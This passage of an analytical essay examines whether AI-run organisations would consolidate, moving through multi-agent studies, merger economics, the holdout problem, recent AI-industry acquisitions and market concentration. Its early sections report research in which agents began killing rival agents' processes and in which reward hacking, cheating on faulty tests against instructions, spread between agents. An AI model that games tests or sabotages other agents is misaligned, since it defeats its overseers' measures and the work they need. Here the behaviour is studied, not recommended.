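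*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest test so far, in which 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, and no researcher directed them. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had needed 11 days and three times as much output.

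That earlier project failed at first because of poor coordination. According to DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, agents lost track of the project and repeated one another's work until they got a platform that recorded which statements depended on which. The larger team managed without the platform, but it had a better model, and Anthropic started it off with 60 statements to prove, a sketch of the proof and 47 results from the first proof. Each agent on the larger team also needed its own virtual machine, because more than half of the team's runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart.

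The Fermat project shows that 1,000 agents can work on one goal for a day, and that better models and tools can overcome failures that seemed to be limits of size. It does not show that 1,000 agents are more efficient than 100, since Anthropic has not reported the same task with a smaller team. Proofs are also unusually easy to share because they divide into parts and a computer can check each part immediately, whereas a company may wait years to find out whether a new factory was a mistake.

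### When copies stop cooperating

Wei Dai's argument requires workers with the same aims, but copies of one model can easily have different ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that the company's agents work well when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear answers. They do much worse as equals with their own goals and nobody in charge.

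Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an extreme case from the same research. Anthropic told several agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. Within four hours of noticing the others, they had decided that rivals were sabotaging them, and they began to shut down each other's processes. Their instructions were incompatible, so this does not refute Wei Dai. But it does mean that running on the same model is not enough to prevent conflict. A large company gives its sales and safety divisions different targets, so an AI-run company would still need some way to settle conflicts between them.

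Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, come closest to comparing a firm with a market. They simulated groups of users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Naming a leader and setting clear priorities helped the agents share a budget. For now, bargaining between agents works much less well than the Coasean argument assumes, at least in small groups doing everyday tasks. The agents also lacked the contracts and prices that a real market would provide.

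Agents with identical instructions can still learn from one another to break them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one widely used setup, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94 per cent after they saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

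Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheat spread until 30 per cent were cheating. Warnings from honest agents limited this to 12 per cent. Such cheating brings back the problem that copies were meant to solve, because workers satisfy whoever measures their work instead of doing what the company needs.

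Two of Vaid's results are more encouraging for a large firm. First, replacing an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, much as Shulman proposed for emulations, removed most of the effect. Agents who had seen one cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for agents who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Second, one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The weakness therefore seems to come from particular models rather than from large teams as such, although other research has found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than a rival.

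These experiments covered one type of problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. A company of millions would do many kinds of work and could keep its divisions from seeing each other's records. But isolation would also stop good ideas from spreading, and Park and colleagues' teams did well because their members could build on each other's discoveries.

Running a company on copies of one agent is risky even if none of them cheat. Hadfield and Koh warn that the copies may all make the same mistake at once, so their errors do not cancel out. If a company that runs on one model has a 1 per cent chance each year of a shared error that destroys 90 per cent of its capital, its typical growth rate falls by about 2.3 percentage points a year. If it had ten equal divisions with different models, and each ran the same risk independently, the reduction would be about 0.9 points. With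 that 1.4-point advantage, a more varied rival that started with equal capital would hold 99 per cent of their combined capital after about 340 years. A large company could protect itself by using several models, but it would then have to make sure that all of them shared its goal.

### A firm with nobody to trade with

Patel does not think one giant firm is inevitable, and he takes his reason from the writer Gwern Branwen. Planning inside a company can be faster than relying on a market, but the company needs an outside measure of whether its plans are good, such as profits and losses. As a firm takes over its suppliers and customers, it sets more of the prices it faces, so it learns less from its profits and losses.

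The economist Ludwig von Mises made a similar objection to socialism in 1920. If one owner has all the machines and mines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price. The owner may not know, then, whether copper is worth more in a power line or a data centre. Park and colleagues' result is similar on a small scale, since their teams could lose their advantage when they had no clear measure of progress.

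A giant firm could imitate a market internally. Patel suggests it might give more capital and computing to departments that perform well, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as performing well. A company with 60 per cent of all capital would also still sell to the owners of the other 40 per cent and could learn from those dealings, so the loss of market prices would seriously hinder it only when few independent owners were left to buy out.

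## Whether factions would sell out to one another

Buying out independent owners is the quickest way for a leader to be rid of them, but a purchase at a fair price leaves both sides as wealthy as before. If A has 40 units of wealth and D has 15, they still have 40 and 15 after A buys D's factories, and D can spend the money on other factories the next day.

Shares can change if the assets are worth more under their new owner. Suppose D's factories would be worth 21 units under A's management instead of 15. If A pays 15, it keeps the whole gain, and its share rises from 40 per cent to 46/106, or 43 per cent. If A pays 21, D takes the whole gain and A's share falls to 38 per cent. A breaks even at a price of 18.6, where it keeps exactly 40 per cent of the gain. In general, a buyer's share rises only if the fraction of the gain it keeps is larger than its existing share of all capital. A faction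 with 90 per cent of all capital would have to keep more than 90 per cent of the gain from each deal to increase its share.

A would also take a long time to own everything through fair purchases. Even if A kept every gain, the others would still have their 60 units, so A would not hold 99 per cent of total capital until that total had grown to 6,000 units.

In real takeovers, buyers rarely keep all of the gain. In a 1983 survey of American takeovers, Michael Jensen and Richard Ruback found that the target's shareholders gained about 30 per cent in successful tender offers and 20 per cent in mergers, while the buyer's shareholders gained about 4 per cent in tender offers and nothing in mergers. Buyers are usually larger than their targets, so 4 per cent of a buyer's value may be a lot of money, but the survey gives little reason to think that buyers take most of the gain.

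Ownership becomes more concentrated if the seller spends the money. If D sells for 15 units and spends them all on forests, 85 units of capital remain and A owns 47 per cent of them. Andrew Carnegie did something similar when he sold his steel company in 1901, took his own payment in bonds, and gave most of his fortune away.

### Paying with shares

A buyer can also pay with its own shares, as A in effect did when the four factions pooled their assets under its management. In that case B, C and D could still outvote A, but unequal voting rights can remove that protection.

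Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has such rights. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. If faction A held 40 ten-vote shares and gave the other factions 60 one-vote shares, it would have 400 of the 460 votes, or 87 per cent, but only 40 per cent of the profits. It could keep buying companies with one-vote shares until it owned just over an eleventh of all the shares, and the other factions still couldn't outvote it.

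Musk's position at SpaceX is close to A's. *SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026) reports that he holds 42 per cent of the equity and 79 per cent of the votes, while *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (Axios, 2026) puts his share of the votes at 85.1 per cent. Only holders of Class B shares can remove him, and he controls most of those shares.

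SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), so xAI's investors received about a fifth of the combined company. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI had itself bought the social network X for $33 billion in shares in March 2025. Neither deal consolidated control, because Musk already controlled all three companies. But the deals did change what investors owned. After the 2026 deal, investors in SpaceX and xAI all held shares in a company that made both rockets and a chatbot.

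A fair price is harder to guarantee when one person controls both buyer and seller. In the merger of SpaceX and xAI, xAI's investors received a fifth of the combined company. If SpaceX was worth $1 trillion and xAI only $150 billion, that share would have been worth $230 billion, and SpaceX's investors would have lost $80 billion to xAI's. But the terms don't look generous to xAI, because the previous valuations of $800 billion for SpaceX and $230 billion for xAI would have given its investors 22 per cent.

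In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion in Class A shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* explains that the average share price over the seven trading days before closing would determine the number of shares. The deal took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

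Cursor's owners received $60 billion in SpaceX stock, about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued the company seven months earlier (Lazarus, 2026, *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*). But they got very little power. SpaceX was worth $2.51 trillion at the time, so $60 billion bought about 2.4 per cent of it and an even smaller share of the votes. SpaceX's rules require a shareholder to own 3 per cent before suing the directors on the company's behalf, so at June prices Cursor's former owners would have fallen short even if one person had held all their shares.

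Payment in shares can also move wealth if the market misjudges the buyer's value. Suppose A's company is worth 40 units but investors believe it is worth 80. A buys D's assets, worth 15 units, with new shares that the market prices at 15. D now owns 15/95 of a company that is really worth 55. That stake is worth 8.7 units, so D loses 6.3 units unless it sells the shares before investors notice their mistake. Franco Granda, an analyst at PitchBook, said of SpaceX that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels". A seller with good forecasts would ask for cash or sell the shares at once, and the loss would then fall on whoever bought the shares.

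### Why two rivals may lose by merging

Rivals in the same market have a reason to merge, because they can charge more with less competition. But *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that, in a standard model of competition, some mergers lower the joint profit of the merging firms.

In the model, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce and the price then adjusts until everything sells. Take the simplest version, in which identical firms have no running costs and the price equals 1 minus total output. Each firm does best by producing half of whatever demand its rivals leave, which gives these results:

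| Independent firms | Output of each | Price | Profit of each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If B and C merge, two firms remain, and the merged firm earns 1/9, less than the 2/16 that B and C earned together before. The merged firm cuts its output from 1/2 to 1/3 to raise the price, and A takes advantage by expanding its output from 1/4 to 1/3. A's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9, although A took no part in the merger. Economists call this the *merger paradox*.

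A merger of all three firms would be profitable, since the merged firm would earn 1/4, while the three separate firms earn 3/16 in total. With straight-line demand and constant costs, a merger has to include at least 80 per cent of the firms to avoid reducing their combined profit. In a market with ten firms, nine would have to join.

When three firms merge into one, their total profit rises by 1/16 at the expense of customers, who lose 5/32, two and a half times as much, through higher prices and forgone purchases. In an economy of factions, the customers are largely other factions. They have their own capital and would lose more from the merger than the firms would gain, so they might build a rival supplier or pay the firms not to merge.

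### Holdouts

Buying every rival would solve the problem of the firm that stays outside, but each rival can then ask for a high price. In *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, Kamien and Zang (1990) modelled owners who bid for one another's firms and found that acquisitions produce a monopoly only in industries with relatively few firms.

The table shows why. Suppose A wants to buy B and C. If C sells, B can refuse and become one of two remaining firms, which would earn it 1/9. B therefore won't accept less than 1/9, and C reasons in the same way. Together they cost 2/9, which leaves A with

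1/4 − 2/9 = 1/36

or less than the 1/16 it began with. An owner in B's position is a *holdout*, someone who refuses to sell because staying independent pays more once the others have sold.

With only two firms, A can buy out B by paying it the 1/9 that B already earns. A keeps 5/36, which is more than its own 1/9, so the purchase succeeds. With four firms, buying out the three holdouts would cost 3/9, which is more than the entire monopoly profit of 1/4.

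An all-or-nothing offer could get around this. A could promise B and C slightly more than 1/16 each, on condition that both accept. If either refuses, all three keep earning 1/16, so B and C both do better by accepting. A then earns nearly 1/8, and its share of the industry's profits rises from a third to almost a half. If the three instead take equal shares in the monopoly, each earns 1/12, and control consolidates without any change in ownership.

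*Mergers for Monopoly* (Mackay, 1984) opens with a quotation to the effect that, unless the law prevents it, anyone could monopolise an industry by buying out its firms and paying the sellers with part of the proceeds. The paper examines how expectations and commitments make this difficult. If firm B refuses firm A's offer to buy it, A still stands to gain from a deal, so B can expect a better offer next week. A's final offer works only if B believes it is final.

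AI agents that can read each other's source code, as in the research Hadfield and Koh describe, might be able to make such offers believable. But B could use the same method to show that it will never sell for less than 1/9. Being better able to commit would help factions reach a deal, and most of the gain might go to whichever side committed first.

### When buying up rivals pays

The paradox depends on how firms compete. Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson showed in 1985 that mergers are profitable when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. If two firms merge and raise their prices, the others raise theirs too, whereas in the Cournot model the others produce more.

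Suppose three AI services, A, B and C, each have sales equal to 1, minus twice their own price, plus half the sum of the other two prices. Each earns a profit of 0.222 when all three are independent. If B and C merge, the profit on each of their services rises to 0.230, but the profit of A, which stays out of the merger, rises more, to 0.242.

In this market A can afford to buy the holdouts. All three services would earn 750 under one management. A pays 242 each for B and C and keeps 266, up from 222. One management then runs the whole industry, but A's share of the profits has risen only from 33 to 35 per cent. The sellers get the rest, which they can invest elsewhere.

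In the same year, Martin Perry and Robert Porter removed another odd feature of the Cournot example, that a firm formed from two others is no bigger than the rival that stayed out. In their model, production needs capital that is in limited supply, and costs rise as a firm produces more from the capital it has. A merged firm owns both partners' capital, so it can produce more cheaply than either could alone, which can make a merger of two firms profitable. Advanced chips and power grid connections are similarly scarce today. The advantage of merging would shrink if outsiders could soon build more of them.

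A leader may also buy something just to keep it from a competitor. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. Suppose A has a monopoly worth 1/4, and somebody is selling an invention that would let D enter the market. D would pay up to 1/9, its profit as one of two firms. A would pay up to

1/4 − 1/9 = 5/36

to avoid the competition, so A outbids D even if it never uses the invention. The reason is that a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together. In patent-race models of this kind, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, an arbitrarily small lead is enough to shut out a rival. In models where past research gives nobody a head start, no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete until one makes the discovery.

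Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that their result assumes nobody can resell a patent. If patents can be resold, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race and can then sell the patent to A for up to 5/36. A keeps its monopoly, but the entrant collects much of the monopoly's value.

Paying high prices for rivals also attracts new ones. Eric Rasmusen's *Entry for Buyout* (1988) analyses firms that enter a market because they hope the incumbent will buy them. If A and a new entrant split the gain from merging equally, A pays the entrant 1/8, or 0.125. An entrant that spent 0.12 to set up would therefore profit by selling out, but would lose money by competing, which would earn it only 1/9, or about 0.11. Two such purchases would cost A its entire monopoly profit. A leader therefore benefits from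 buying its rivals only if new ones can't easily replace them, which was also an assumption of the argument for a single conglomerate.

### The American merger wave of 1895 to 1904

Hundreds of American manufacturers overcame the holdout problem at the end of the nineteenth century, as Naomi Lamoreaux describes in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* (1985). More than 1,800 firms disappeared into consolidations, many of which joined a large number of rivals at once and paid them mostly in shares. Of the 93 consolidations whose market shares Lamoreaux could trace, 72 controlled at least 40 per cent of their industries, and 42 at least 70 per cent.

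She attributes the wave largely to price wars. Many of the firms were new and closely matched, and had borrowed heavily to build large plants. When demand collapsed after 1893, each cut prices to keep its plant running. AI factions with similar technology and expensive data centres could end up in a similar position, and might also prefer a merger to a long price war.

US Steel bought a dominant position but gradually lost it. Formed in 1901 around Carnegie's old company, it began with about two thirds of American steel production. Its share fell to about half over the next decade or so and to about a third by the 1930s. No court broke it up, and the Supreme Court refused to in 1920. The company kept its prices high, and smaller producers expanded, much as the outsider does in the Cournot model. Fear of the antitrust laws may also have discouraged it from fighting harder or buying more competitors,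 so its decline doesn't show what a leader would do without such laws.

### What AI companies have bought

Many of the largest recent deals among AI companies have involved Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In December 2025 it announced an agreement with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, but did not buy the company. The price was $17 billion according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), and $20 billion according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Investors had previously valued all of Groq at about $7 billion.

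The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. Groq still sells cloud computing under its own name, so the number of competitors has not formally changed. 许 writes in *规避反垄断审查？*, a Chinese business report, that the department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal, and may find nothing wrong. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that his agency had begun to examine similar arrangements. Deals like this make it harder to measure how far control has consolidated, because a company can lose its best people and the exclusive use of its technology without changing owners.

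In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. That is about 86 times the platform's annual revenue of $150 million. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a main channel for distributing AI, and whether Nvidia could use that control to hurt rivals. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

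The platform's small revenue makes European review uncertain. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, explains that the European Union normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies have EU turnover above €250 million. The European Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026 on whether regulators could review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, another start-up below that threshold. If they could not, a leader would have an incentive to buy potential rivals while they were still small. Granda saw a similar motive in SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which he described as a cheap way to "ensure no rival owns it". Gilbert and Newbery made the same argument about patents.

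At least one government has undone a completed sale of an AI company. Meta bought Manus, a Singapore-based developer of AI agents, for about $2 billion in December 2025, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Manus had begun in China, and in April 2026 China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). In August Manus said it would soon be independent again, according to the business news aggregator Autobound (2026).

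A bigger merger may follow. In October 2026 Musk suggested combining SpaceX with Tesla. A former Justice Department official said the antitrust risks were real, although regulators tend to see mergers between different stages of a supply chain as good for competition (Gold, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, 2026). By early December the companies had not agreed on terms. *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the merger would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares.

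None of these deals joined two of the leading AI developers. Most brought together companies that do different things, or companies that Musk already controlled. This is roughly what the merger paradox would predict, because a chip maker that buys a platform for sharing models can benefit without cutting its output. Antitrust law probably explains at least as much, since a merger of two leading developers would very likely draw a challenge. Rivals can also use each other's assets without merging. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, even though SpaceX owns a competing AI developer.

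Cursor and Groq each fetched about twice their last valuation or more. Some of that may reflect growth since then, particularly at Cursor, whose annualised revenue had reached $4 billion. Still, founders and investors seem to have received a large part of what the buyers hoped to gain. These deals have put more of the industry under a few managements, but have also made a number of other people very rich.

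### Sellers with goals of their own

A faction that sells its factories may care what the buyer does with them, but often this makes no difference. If the forest faction gets a fair price and can buy woodland with it, the sale doesn't harm its forests.

The seller's minimum price rises if the buyer would use the assets against the seller's goal. Suppose D, the forest faction, owns factories worth 15 units to itself and 21 to A, which would clear some woodland to expand them. If D values that woodland at 4 units, it won't sell for less than 19, and the deal still goes through. If D values it at 8, its minimum is 23 and the deal fails. A promise from A not to clear the woodland could then make the sale possible. If the factories were worth 19 to A without clearing the woodland, any price between 15 and 19 would benefit both.

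Such a promise protects a faction only as far as it can be enforced. Nvidia has pledged to keep Hugging Face open and to support other companies' chips, but ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate because they fear that Nvidia will make open-source AI dependent on its hardware. Two factions that distrust such pledges might instead build a shared successor that pursues both their goals, if each could verify what the successor would do.

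Some objections to a sale have no obvious price. Manus's owners were willing to sell, and Meta paid them $2 billion, but China's government apparently objected to the transfer of advanced technology, and paying the owners did not address that objection.

How much a faction wants also affects whether it sells. A forest faction that needs only a fixed area of woodland might trade everything else for a secure guarantee of that area. The telescope faction always has a use for more capital, so it would sell only if it could earn at least as much by reinvesting the proceeds. Buyouts might therefore remove the most easily satisfied factions first and leave the leader facing those that are hardest to buy out.

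The last sellers take the greatest risk. Once A has bought out nearly every other faction, there may be nobody left who can make it pay its debts and dividends. If B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A will then stop paying, B needs a claim with a face value of 31.25 units to replace 25 units of its own capital. Each earlier sale increases this danger for everyone who holds a claim on A, but a seller has little reason to include the harm to others in its price. The factions could therefore sell out one at a time even if they would all have preferred that nobody sold.

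Factions with distant goals have the most reason to refuse. If A has a 1 per cent chance of defaulting each year, B's claim on A has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Staying independent beside a much larger faction is also dangerous, so B would have to judge whether A was more likely to break its promises or to seize B's factories.

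## Winner-take-all markets and the record of the AI industry

A leader that cannot buy out its rivals may still take their customers. In a *winner-take-all market*, a small lead in quality or cost brings nearly all the sales, and the other sellers shrink or close. The argument for a single conglomerate depends on it having at least one protected market of this kind, whose profits pay for everything else. Some economists and legal scholars have warned that AI may be such a market.

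### What makes a market tip

A market *tips* when one seller's lead brings advantages that enlarge the lead, until hardly anyone buys from the others.

High fixed costs can lead to a single winner if each further sale costs little. Suppose an AI model costs 100 to train and 1 per customer to run. One company with 100 customers spends 200 in total, or 2 per customer. Two companies that split those customers evenly spend 300 in total, or 3 per customer. If one gains customers from the other, its cost per customer falls, so it can cut its price and draw away more.

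A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of splitting Q into two parts.

Markets can also tip toward a single product because of network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. A messaging service with 100 users can connect 4,950 pairs of users, while one with 50 users can connect only 1,225. Newcomers will usually join the larger service even if the smaller one works a little better.

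Users' data can have a similar effect. A company whose search engine has more users learns sooner which results people want, and the better results attract still more users. The strength of this effect depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. If the company learns almost nothing from the billionth search, a smaller rival soon knows nearly as much.

### How many firms a market can support

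High fixed costs do not always produce a monopoly, because a large market can pay for them several times over. In the Cournot model used earlier for mergers, each of N identical firms earned 1/(N + 1)². If the market is S times as large, each earns S/(N + 1)², out of which it has to pay a fixed cost F. New firms enter as long as they can cover that cost, so entry stops at

N = √(S/F) − 1

The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a larger market may not attract more firms. In some industries, F is roughly the cost of one efficient factory, whatever the size of the market. In others, firms compete by spending on research or advertising. The same improvement wins more sales in a larger market, so it is worth spending more, and F grows with S.

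| Market size (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | S/F | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 9 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 19 |
| 400 | 4 | 100 | 9 |
| 400 | 16 | 25 | 4 |

Sutton tested this on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, large markets could have many small producers. Where firms advertised heavily, the leaders kept a substantial share of sales however large the market was. His theory sets a minimum level of concentration, which can be far below that of a market with one firm. In the formula, a market has room for only one firm when S/F is between 4 and 9.

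Chip manufacturing has become much more concentrated. The blogger tmychow notes in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that 26 companies made chips at the 130-nanometre standard in the early 2000s, but only three made the 7-nanometre chips of 2020. A leading factory now costs about a thousand times as much as one did in the early 1970s. Demand for chips grew enormously in those years, but the cost of staying among the leaders evidently grew faster.

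### AI models as a market in 2024

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examined whether AI developers would follow the same path and found that the market had recently become much more competitive. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, 39 per cent through OpenAI itself and 30 per cent through Microsoft. By November 2024, 16 developers had a model better than the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers, the top model beat the next one only about 55 per cent of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

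Korinek and Vipra nevertheless saw strong pressures towards concentration. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year, and spending on it about threefold. If fixed costs tripled every year and the market stayed the same size, the market would soon support no firms. Starting from S/F = 100, the formula gives nine firms, then four after one year, two after two years and none after three. But the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra left open whether it would grow faster than fixed costs.

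Korinek and Vipra also pointed to economies of scope. A single model can edit text, check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. Users also tend to stay with a system they know, which gives the leader some protection. Network effects looked much weaker than in social media, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. User data helped the leader somewhat, but they cited the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a firm that is behind can benefit more from such data if the data's value diminishes quickly enough.

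AI adds a pressure toward concentration that social networks and railways never had. A developer with better models can use them to build the next generation sooner, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. The leader then moves further ahead, as long as research does not become harder too quickly. This prediction is easy to test by checking whether the gap between leader and followers widens.

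### The argument that followers can catch up cheaply

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online supplement, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market. They cite guesses that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train. Running OpenAI's models for all its users might cost about $5 billion, and the company expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

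Those figures still fit the strict definition of a natural monopoly, because one company would spend $6 billion to serve these users and two would spend $7 billion. But the second training run adds only a sixth to the total cost, and customers might gladly pay that much more for a choice of models. Goldstein and Salib note that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at mathematics and another at code.

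Goldstein and Salib's main argument is about *fast followers*, developers that match the best models some months later at much lower cost. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue because better methods keep lowering the cost of training, and because performance rises slowly with computing power. Early research on language models found that prediction error is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the exponent −0.05, so a model trained with a tenth of the computing power has only about 12 per cent more error.

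It is less clear how much a follower saves by waiting. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months. A follower that waits six months would still pay 59 per cent of the leader's cost. DeepSeek's twentyfold saving came almost two years after GPT-4. More recent estimates show a faster fall. Epoch AI finds that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year, which would cut the six-month follower's cost to 41 per cent. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16 to 60 times a year for developers that are catching up, and the follower would then pay only 13 to 25 per cent. DeepSeek's $5 million also leaves out the research before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

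Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will protect the leader. Developers now improve their models largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires good problems and realistic practice environments more than records of what users typed. But they think data from real work could become important again, for instance if a model had to learn an electrician's job by directing a person on site.

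### Who was earning the money in late 2026

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveys American companies about their use of AI. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives these shares of what companies spend on direct access to language models:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Herfindahl index, without smaller sellers | 0.28 | 0.41 |

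The three developers' combined share of all business spending on AI, including applications, rose from 50 per cent to 69 per cent in a year, as would happen in a market that was starting to tip.

But Anthropic had replaced OpenAI as the leader in this market, despite OpenAI's large early lead. Anthropic had sold so little in 2023 that Korinek and Vipra counted it among the "others" in their figures. Google lost more than half its share in a year.

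Other companies lead on other measures. In an August 2026 survey of 162 businesses, 33 per cent named OpenAI as their main platform for building AI agents, 24 per cent named Google and 11 per cent named Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, suggested in the same month that OpenAI was regaining customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). If the market had already tipped to one company, the same company would come first on almost any measure.

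Prices are a better test of whether followers can compete away a leader's profits. The followers here are mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their average price fell by about two thirds between September 2025 and September 2026, to $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use), according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's survey. Closed models cost about $0.70 per million tokens. Open models' share of use rose from 11 to 19 per cent, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent.

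Customers were therefore paying more than five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, and most still preferred the closed models. Some of the price difference is due to the many small, weak models in the open group. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best open model costs 60 per cent as much as the best closed one. Even so, buyers value a model that is a few months ahead much more than Goldstein and Salib's argument suggests.

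The followers may yet put pressure on these prices. The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Competition between the leaders also has some effect. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic's hard line on discounts has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. A seller that can refuse discounts has some market power, but Anthropic is not a monopolist, because its customers can go to OpenAI instead.

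Spending on open models is concentrated. Moonshot AI's Kimi models take 61 per cent of it, DeepSeek's 15 per cent and Z.AI's GLM models 11 per cent. The Herfindahl index for this group is also about 0.41. However, other companies can host Kimi and keep much of the revenue, so a free model's popularity gives its developer less power than a similar share would give Anthropic.

Menlo's figures also bear on the question Korinek and Vipra left open. Business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold, from $33 billion to $177 billion a year. Menlo estimates that developers were spending $102.5 billion a year building models, or 58 cents for every dollar businesses spent using AI. As Sutton's theory would predict, a much larger market has mostly led to more expensive research and has not made room for dozens of leading developers.

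This also weakens Goldstein and Salib's comparison of a $1 billion training run with $13 billion of revenue. A company that wants to stay at the front has to pay for experiments, staff and failed attempts as well as the final run. If three developers are duplicating much of one another's research, a single developer in their place could save tens of billions of dollars a year, but it would also try fewer ideas. Goldstein and Salib think that at this stage the benefits of several companies trying different approaches outweigh the waste.

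### How far behind the followers were

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

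The lag has no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it in November 2026. Using a different index, Epoch AI earlier estimated the average gap at three months, and later at four months for the period since January 2026.

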